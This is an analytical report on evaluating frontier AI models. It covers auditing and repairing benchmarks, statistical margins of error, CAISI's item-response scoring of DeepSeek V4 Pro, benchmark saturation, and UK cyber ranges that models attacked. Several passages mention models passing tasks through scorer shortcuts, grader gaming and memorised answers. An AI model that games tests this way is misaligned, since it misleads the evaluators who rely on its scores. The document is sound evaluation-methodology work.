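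OpenAI selected tasks that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find many that accept wrong solutions. CAISI's log search found a few wrong solutions that had passed. A commissioner should check passes as well as failures, or its repairs will only raise scores. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, in July 2026. A commissioner that moves to a successor benchmark should budget for a similar audit.

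Benchmarks with definite answers need audits too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, describes a correction that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. The 42% figure doesn't measure how many points models had lost because of the errors. The corrected tier was useful for only about three months before Epoch declared it saturated.

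CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified in the DeepSeek evaluation, which was published more than two months after OpenAI's audit. NIST reported the SWE-bench Verified scores next to those from PortBench, a held-out software benchmark that CAISI built itself.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
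| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The four models look much closer on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench. Both benchmarks rank them in the same order, but the gap between first and last is 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 37 on PortBench. Faulty tests may have held back the best models on SWE-bench Verified, and contamination may have helped the others. The tasks also differ, and so did the token budgets, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The scores alone don't show how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

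A flawed benchmark is worth keeping for a while because it lets testers compare new models with old ones that may no longer be available, and lets outsiders compare the government's results with their own. Doolpa also reports that CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results for the DeepSeek model. This is good practice because a tester who drops benchmarks after seeing the results can keep only those that give the preferred answer. Critics complained that held-out benchmarks such as PortBench are biased against open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for private tests. If CAISI had used only PortBench to test software engineering, outsiders could not have checked any of its results in that field.

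The case for dropping SWE-bench Verified is stronger when a decision depends on the absolute score or the size of a gap in scores. I think CAISI should keep using the benchmark to check that its set-up works and to compare new results with older ones, but should give the scores no weight in its main conclusions. It could also report a second score that leaves out the tasks with known faults, alongside the full score, so that the old series continues and readers can see how much the faults matter.

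### Who keeps the code working

A benchmark with perfect answers can still stop working when someone updates software it depends on. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks for AISI's Inspect software, illustrates the upkeep needed to prevent this. AISI, the Canadian Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, launched it in November 2024, and Arcadia has maintained it under contract to AISI since January 2025. CAISI, METR and RAND also use the collection, and CAISI based its version of Cybench on the public version in Inspect Evals.

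The collection had more than 70 benchmarks in mid-2025 and more than 90 by September. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how volunteers expanded it. They worked in groups of five to ten under a project manager, and each had five weeks to turn a published benchmark into working Inspect code. They wrote a plan, built the code, and tested each other's work in pairs. Reviewers also read logs to check that a person or a leading model could complete the items.

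The maintainers then compared the scores with published ones and investigated any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were common because researchers often don't report settings such as the temperature. Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so contributors often used a random sample of up to 10–20% of the items or $100.

Sampling error makes the 5% limit unreliable. If a model's true score is 50% and the tester runs 100 items, chance alone will move the result by more than 5 points about a third of the time. An implementation with a fault that lowers the model's score by 8 points would still pass the check about a quarter of the time. Testers could run more items for important benchmarks, or compare individual answers with the original logs if the builder has kept them.

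Abbas and colleagues had to repeat the manual tests whenever someone changed a benchmark, and wanted to automate them. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* now requires contributors to test their changes, run a few items from start to finish, and read the transcripts where relevant. It advises them to raise a benchmark's version number if a change could affect its results or how people use it.

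A government using these benchmarks should also check who maintains the code. Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new benchmarks. Builders instead keep the code elsewhere and add the benchmark to a register, and the maintainers no longer enforce the quality standards they once applied to new code. The builder presumably remains responsible for repairs, so registration does not guarantee that anyone will fix a fault.

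A benchmark's version number doesn't reflect changes in the outside software it depends on. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, released version 4.0.0 of a widely used package, some benchmarks stopped working. Arcadia Impact warned in a funding proposal from autumn 2025 that other software conflicts can change how a benchmark works without anyone noticing. That is worse than a crash, because the tester still gets a plausible score. Running the reference solutions every month, even when the benchmark itself hasn't changed, would catch many of these problems.

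Arcadia's proposal also shows that the funding was fragile. Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for three full-time staff from September to November 2025. It got £53,000, which was enough for only 1.2 full-time staff, because AISI's budget was tight and the sum now had to cover value-added tax. Arcadia had promised to respond to bug reports within three days. To meet its response times in more than 80% of cases, it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time, presumably per week, but expected to have fewer than 45.

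Eight staff at AISI and CAISI sent detailed feedback. Faults included crashes, badly configured tools and undetected cheating. Users didn't fully trust the code, so they did their own checks, and several teams could repeat the same work. Arcadia explained that most builders never expected governments to use their benchmarks before a model's release, and had little incentive to spend time on careful engineering.

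Private donors filled the gap with $50,000 through Manifund, a site for charitable grants. Two of them thought a larger funder should take over in the long term. I agree, because several governments rely on this code and a shortage of a few tens of thousands of pounds nearly stopped bug fixes.

The additional money raised the budget to about £90,000 for three months, or roughly £1,000 per benchmark. At that rate, a year's upkeep of one benchmark costs about £4,000, near the lower end of what AISI offered for a single bounty task. A cyber range would cost far more to maintain than a set of public questions, and Arcadia had help from volunteers, who can't work on secret items. Still, the comparison suggests that upkeep costs little compared with construction and that governments have little excuse for neglecting it.

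Secret benchmarks also need tighter rules about who maintains them. One of Arcadia's engineers was under contract to Anthropic at the same time. That is harmless for public code, but a commissioner would want to know about it before giving the engineer access to held-out items.

### A repair routine

A maintainer can deal with most faults in six steps:

1. Record the fault, the version of the benchmark and the items it affects, and warn everyone who uses the scores.
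2. Find the cause in the logs and search the other items for the same fault.
3. Make the repair, then run the reference solution, an empty answer and the attempt that exposed the fault through the scorer.
4. Give the benchmark a new version number and send the repair to everyone with a copy, including those with private versions.
5. Decide which old scores to recalculate or rerun.
6. Publish the new scores with a note on what changed, and keep the old ones on record.

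Overwriting an old score would make it impossible to understand decisions that relied on it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared database of test results, offers a way to avoid this. Its maintainers never edit a result after accepting it, but add a correction or retraction instead. If two sources report different scores for the same model, they keep both.

The fifth step depends on what the maintainer changed.

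| Change | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|
| Documentation or speed only | Keep them, after a short run to confirm that nothing else changed |
| Wrong answer key | Mark the saved answers again |
| Removed items | Recalculate from the remaining items |
| Scorer missed correct work | Mark the saved logs again if they contain enough evidence, otherwise rerun the affected items |
| Scorer passed a shortcut | Mark the attempts as failures for now, then rerun the affected items |
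| Prompt, tools, internet access or environment | Rerun the affected items |
| Construct | Start a new series |

If a model can pass a task by a shortcut, fixing the fault usually requires rerunning the model, because it may have stopped once the shortcut let it pass. A rerun may also be needed when the scorer examines a live server, as in CVE-Bench, because the server no longer exists by the time the maintainer finds the fault. Builders can avoid some of these reruns by saving the server's final state with each log.

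The commissioner can delay some reruns after a repair. If all items count equally, a repair can't change a score by more than the share of items it affects. Suppose a government would act if a model scored 50% on a 40-item benchmark, and the model scored 40%. A repair to two items could raise its score by at most 5 percentage points, so the decision stands and the rerun can wait. A repair to nine items could raise it by up to 22.5 points, so the commissioner should rerun those items before anyone relies on the result again.

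Retesting models on repaired items is affordable for small cyber tasks. Five attempts at each of 12 repaired items by ten models would take 600 runs, or about $6,000 at AISI's reported average of $10 per run. The commissioner can start with models still in use and those whose scores are close to a threshold.

If a developer has withdrawn an old model, the commissioner can't rerun it and can compare it with newer models only on the items that the repair didn't change. The repair to CVE-Bench changed nine of its 40 tasks, so the comparison would use the other 31, provided that nothing else about the test had changed.

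## Computing scores and comparing models

A comparison based on 31 items leaves a lot to chance, and so does a score based on 100. If a model solves 70 of 100 items, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 points

The model's true success rate on items of this kind is therefore probably between 61% and 79%. The formula works badly for very small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed an attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The formula gives 10% plus or minus 19 points, a range that includes negative success rates. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives roughly 2% to 40%.

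### More attempts or more items

New items usually reduce uncertainty more than repeated attempts do. To work out by how much, suppose the tester gives a model *n* items and *K* attempts at each:

margin of error = 1.96 × √((*B* + *W* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

*B* measures how much the model's success rate varies from item to item, and *W* measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same item. Extra attempts reduce only the effect of *W*, while extra items reduce the effects of both.

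In the example, *B* and *W* add up to 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3). If *B* is 0.14 and *W* is 0.07, five attempts at each of the 100 items narrow the margin only from 9 points to about 8. One attempt at each of 500 items takes the same number of runs and narrows the margin to 4 points.

A tester who treats five attempts at 100 items as 500 separate items would also report a margin of 4 points, about half the correct figure. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one usually reported.

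Related items cause the same problem. Suppose the 100 items are five tasks on each of 20 simulated networks. A model that can't find its way around one network may fail all five tasks on it, so the five results tell the tester less than five unrelated ones would. For groups of *m* items whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With five tasks per network and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 100 items give about as much information as 33 unrelated ones, and the margin of error is about 16 points instead of 9. A commissioner should therefore ask bidders how many separate networks, papers or experiments their items come from, as well as how many items they will write.

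### Comparing models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, both scores depend on which questions the builder happened to write, so the tester can compare the models more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference in score on each question and then the uncertainty of the average difference.

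Say Model A solves 70 of 100 items and Model B solves 60. If they had taken different items, the difference would be 10 points with a margin of about 13, which could easily be chance. But suppose they took the same items, 15 of which only A solved and 5 of which only B solved. The margin is then:

1.96 × √((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) ÷ 100) ≈ 0.085, or about 8.5 points

The 10-point lead is now fairly good evidence that A is better. A government can do this calculation only if it has kept the result for every item, so it should save these results even when it publishes only the averages.

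Comparing many models also increases the risk of false positives. Thirty-five models make 595 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would find about 30 "significant" differences. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. He tried it on six models and 1,497 shared questions, and recommends using both the pairing and the correction before ranking models.

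### NIST AI 800-3

Whether the choice of items should count as a source of uncertainty depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar items that the benchmark could have included.

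The table gives the margins of error for the example above, where *B* is 0.14 and *W* is 0.07.

| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one attempt each | ±5 points | ±9 points |
| 100 items, five attempts each | ±2 points | ±8 points |
| 500 items, one attempt each | ±2 points | ±4 points |

Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a new hosting provider serves the model properly, because the tester only needs to know whether the score on the same items has changed. A claim about a model's skill at chemistry requires generalized accuracy, as do most claims that interest ministers.

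Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version for items scored right or wrong is:

log(*p*ᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *α* + *β*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ, where *u*ⱼ ~ N(0, *τ*²)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* solves item *j*. Dividing it by 1 − *p*ᵢⱼ gives the odds, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, which lets the tester add effects without predicting a probability above 100%. *α* is a shared starting level, *β*ᵢ is the ability of model *i*, and *u*ⱼ is the easiness of item *j*. "Mixed" means each AI model gets its own fixed value, while item easiness follows a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*. The bell curve lets the tester extend the result to items that nobody has written.

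For example, if *α* + *β*ᵢ is 0.85, the model has a 70% chance of solving an item of average difficulty, a 46% chance if the item is one unit harder, and an 86% chance if it is one unit easier. The model's generalized accuracy, the average over the whole bell curve, is about 65% if *τ* is 1.5.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a ranking on the published questions might not hold on new ones.

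The mixed model can also be used to study the items. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one on reading tables and one on logical fallacies. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. The formula above therefore implies that extra questions would help more on the table task and extra attempts more on the fallacy task.

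The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the shape of the bell curve, that are harder to defend for a small government benchmark. If a commissioner orders two networks of each of 12 kinds, they aren't a random sample of company networks, and 24 items are too few to show the shape of the curve. A held-out benchmark may also have results from only a handful of models. For such benchmarks, the simple average with a correctly calculated margin is probably a safer headline figure, with the mixed model used to find odd items.

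Even with a well-chosen statistical model, finding no evidence of a difference between systems doesn't show that they perform equally. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a mixed model to compare systems answering yes/no questions about 200 papers, and found no evidence that four of them differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Those four may still differ from it by less than the test could detect.

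### What an average hides

Two models that score 70% can behave very differently. One might solve the same 70% of items every time and fail the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each item. If each model makes five attempts at a randomly chosen item, the first has a 70% chance of succeeding all five times, and the second only 17%. But the second has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 70% for the first.

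Princeton University researchers who commented on NIST's draft guidance consider this a serious gap in current practice. They evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that agents often got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. They measured reliability through consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. They called the findings preliminary because they had used a limited set of benchmarks.

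They want testers to report how much results vary on each task, because failures that always affect the same tasks are easier to fix. They also found that wrong answer keys distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. For example, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

Most of their examples concern businesses that need an agent to work every time, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Reporting only Kimi K3's average, step 17 of 32, would hide its one complete attack.

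### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, shows how a government can combine very different benchmarks into one figure. It used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out: CAISI's own PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, and a semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

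| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |
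| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | Fitted score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

The fitted score comes from an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI used the simplest version:

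*p* = *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

*θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the item's difficulty, and *p* is the probability of success. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time. The software finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the passes and failures, so an item that nearly every model fails gets a high difficulty.

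*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) explains that this method is useful when models haven't all taken the same test. CAISI could therefore fit 35 models using 16 benchmarks, more than the nine in the table. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain.

In the standard version of this simple model, the ability estimate depends only on how many items an AI model solved, not which ones (see Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*). More complex versions also estimate how well each item separates strong AI models from weak ones, so two AI models with equal accuracy can get different ability scores (*Position*, 2025). CAISI chose the simple version because it was easy to use and predicted results well.

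### What 460 points mean

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a given item by three. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are higher by a factor of:

3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

The factor of 12.5 applies to the odds of success, not the probability. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves an item half the time, the odds rise from 1 to 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves an item 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time.

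The gap looks much smaller in the benchmark averages. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, the odds at 79% are only about 4.4 times the odds at 46%. Both figures can be right, because a benchmark contains many items that are too easy or too hard to separate the models. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had success rates of 1%, 50% and 99% on three items, a model with 12.5 times the odds on each would get about 11%, 93% and 99.9%. The averages would be 50% and 68%, and the odds would differ by a factor of only about two.

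The margins of error also matter when two models have similar scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, but the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points if the errors in the two scores are independent, so it was reasonable for CAISI to describe the two models as similar.

### From points to eight months

To convert the score into a lag, CAISI plotted models by release date and fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind, and that the American lead tends to stay about the same over time.

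GPT-5.5 also came out in April, so American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. At this rate, the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score equals about half a month, but it covers only the statistical uncertainty in the fit. CAISI gave no margin of error for the lag itself, which also depends on the choice of benchmarks and their weights. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which item response models gave unstable rankings when the sample of models was small or clustered. CAISI's 35 models probably include many closely related ones from the same developers.

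The cyber score adds to the uncertainty because CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the benchmark's 285 challenges. With item response theory, a tester can estimate a model's ability from the challenges it attempted, predict its chance of solving each of the others, and average the results. This is a sensible way to save money, but the prediction depends on the assumption that one ability explains all the results. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that missing results in AI tests are often not random, and CAISI did not state how many challenges the model attempted or how it chose them. Since CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber benchmark in the table, an error there could noticeably affect the final score.

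A single ability score also hides uneven skills. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which should give it about three times the odds of answering any given item correctly. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Some of those leads may be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that the models have different strengths. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes versions of item response theory with several abilities. These would show such differences, but producing a single ranking would require choosing how to weight the abilities.

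For a decision about one risk, such as cyberattacks, results from the relevant domain are more useful than a combined score or an estimate of how many months a model lags behind. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on cyber tasks and published 95% intervals for its success at writing exploits, NIST reported. The Decoder reported that the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's true success rate is therefore probably below about 7%.

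### Objections to the eight-month figure

Outsiders can't check PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 items that CAISI used. Secret tests are disputed in general, but in this case a reader can estimate how much the secrecy matters by averaging the scores in different ways. The table uses simple averages, not CAISI's fitted scores.

| What the average includes | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
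| All benchmarks, equal weight for each domain | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| All benchmarks, equal weight for each benchmark | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| Equal domains, without the two held-out benchmarks | 84% | 75% | 71% |
| Equal domains, without the held-out benchmarks or cyber | 89% | 85% | 84% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 in every row, so there is a gap even without the secret tests. The size of the gap depends on three benchmarks. Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6, which was about two months old at the time.

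Weighting the domains equally is simple, but it is also open to challenge. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 would make up a fifth of the result and each mathematics test a fifteenth. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, whose scores NIST published, had no benchmark for abstract reasoning. Adding that domain lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's relative position, although there are good reasons to test a skill that older benchmarks did not cover.

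CAISI's main defence is that it committed to the suite in advance. But it had already tested several Chinese models by then, so it could have had a good idea of their weaknesses. Publishing a dated list of benchmarks and weights before the next model comes out would be more convincing. CAISI also promised fuller descriptions of its method and of PortBench, but seems to have published neither.

Critics also compare the result with public rankings. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as evidence of a widening gap and contrasted it with an index by the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had stayed fairly constant. These readings may be partly compatible, because if models in both countries improve faster over time, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

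Other estimates of the lag are mostly a little shorter. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's own data put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier. But DeepSeek's technical report conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), so the real disagreement is smaller than CAISI's comparison suggests. AISI later put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model four to seven months behind leading closed models, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported, though AISI's study appears to have covered only cyber tasks. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but a lag of somewhere between four and nine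 months seems a fair reading of them.

The Decoder also wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented an earlier evaluation partly as a warning about national security. The American lead also matters for policy. For example, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations treated a lead of about seven months as evidence that chip export controls were working.

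CAISI did take steps to make the comparison fair. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the model's published GPQA-Diamond score. It also reported that the model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavourable to American companies. The differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, which Digital Today misreported as "41 to 53 percent better". This doesn't prove that CAISI was neutral, but there is no sign that it altered a score. It is more reasonable to suspect bias in the choice of tests and the emphasis on a single number.

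That number may influence policy less than its critics fear. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let American companies slow down safely, and none of them had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

### Contamination and other explanations

DeepSeek V4 Pro looked better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported than on those that CAISI added. Training on the public items could have produced this pattern, but so could several other causes.

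DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model. It may have trained the model heavily on mathematics and science, which would improve the model's real ability in those subjects without helping it much with abstract puzzles. Some public benchmarks are also so easy for current models that a weaker model can score almost as high as a stronger one. The GPQA-Diamond check makes a fault in CAISI's hosting less likely, though it doesn't cover long agentic tasks.

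The test settings could also have contributed. CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and a budget of 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Equal settings make a comparison fairer in one sense, but they favour models that work well with that scaffold and need fewer tokens. CAISI could check this by rerunning a few tasks with a larger budget.

Two of CAISI's results count against contamination as the main cause. First, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap was 32 points for GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability. PortBench may be harder for models at this level, unless both had trained on SWE-bench Verified. Second, CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University, and players often post solutions to such challenges online. If DeepSeek V4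 Pro had memorised many of those solutions, it should have scored higher than the 32% it got.

These results don't rule out contamination on particular benchmarks, such as the mathematics contests from 2024 and 2025. A set of new problems of the same difficulty would test for this contamination directly, and would take much less work to write for a mathematics contest than for a cyber range.

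## Recognising saturation and replacing a benchmark

New problems of the same difficulty can expose contamination, but they don't help once models can solve almost everything at that difficulty. The benchmark is then saturated, and the commissioner needs a harder one. A replacement takes months to order and build, so the commissioner has to notice signs of saturation while the old benchmark still works.

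### Signs of saturation

One sign of saturation is that the leading models score within each other's margins of error. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If so, the two models were three successes apart in 105 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

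The two models were tied, but both still failed more than a quarter of the time, so the benchmark was not saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "saturation" only when the leading models are tied close to the benchmark's ceiling, and "stagnation" when they are tied well below it.

Testers can also recognise saturation by examining the items the best model still fails. Suppose it fails 6 of 100 items, and specialists find that 5 of the 6 have a wrong answer key or a broken server. The model has solved 94 of the 95 sound items, so the next model can legitimately gain only one point. If the next model scores 98%, the tester should look for memorised answers or grader gaming.

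A benchmark can also have too few hard items to show the limit of a model's ability. AISI uses a set of 70 cyber tasks for comparisons over time, only eight of which are at expert level. A model that failed all eight, with one attempt each, could still have a success rate of up to 31% on tasks of that kind. If a model solved all eight, testers would learn almost nothing about what else it could do.

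Akhtar and colleagues turn the first sign into a number by comparing the best score with the fifth best:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the uncertainty. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how they calculate the uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. If the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 92% on 400 items, the index is 0.86, but it would be 0.05 if they used the full number of items.

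The index also treats the best score so far as the highest achievable, so some of the 29 benchmarks may still be hard, with the leading models tied. A commissioner would do better to use ordinary margins of error and read the answers that models got wrong.

Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent saturation, because secrecy stops models from memorising the items but not from getting better at the task. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but this evidence is weak because they had only four private ones.

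### Ranking models and ruling out danger

When a benchmark saturates, a government may no longer be able to use it to rank models, to show that a model is below a dangerous level of ability, or both. If five models all score between 2% and 4% on a difficult cyber range, the government can't rank them by those scores, but it has good evidence that none of them can reliably carry out the attack the range simulates. If three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a test where the government considers 50% dangerous, it can rank them well but can't show that any of them is below the dangerous level.

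AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Governments often need to know the upper limit of a model's capabilities more than how it ranks against other models. A benchmark can stop measuring that limit while it still ranks models, as happened with AISI's cyber range.

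### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, so the tester can measure partial progress as well as complete runs. The table shows results from 2026. Where the sources give a token limit, it is 100 million per run.

| Reported | Model | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
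| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| August | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| August | Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The May results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and the August ones from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The rise from three complete runs to six could be partly due to chance, but the average number of steps leaves little doubt that models improved.

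The range can no longer rank the best models cheaply, even though seven complete runs out of ten is not a perfect score. AISI would need about 170 runs of each model to measure the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% to within 10 points. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run with Claude Opus cost about $85. At that price, 170 runs would cost roughly $15,000 per model and would measure performance on only one network.

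The range is still useful for weaker models. It clearly separates Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model that reached step 11 on average. But it can no longer support a claim that the leading models are unable to attack a network like this one.

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the most capable models, and it began building harder ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on a range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

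Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, from a second-hand summary, that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. The model solved the range in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

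GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed Zero Energy every time. It had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The next OpenAI model AISI tested solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so the range's success rate never separated the leading models. The lack of a planted route made the range more realistic, but it probably made this problem worse, because AISI had no fixed list of steps on which a failing model could show progress.

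The two Astra models still differ in speed and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can still use speed and cost to rank models after every model passes, but these measures don't show the upper limit of the models' ability.

A badly configured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without passwords. This weakens any claim that they could break in from outside. It matters less for a claim about attacks from inside, because The Last Ones also starts with access to the network. AISI plans to fix the configuration and test both starting positions separately, according to Mathur.

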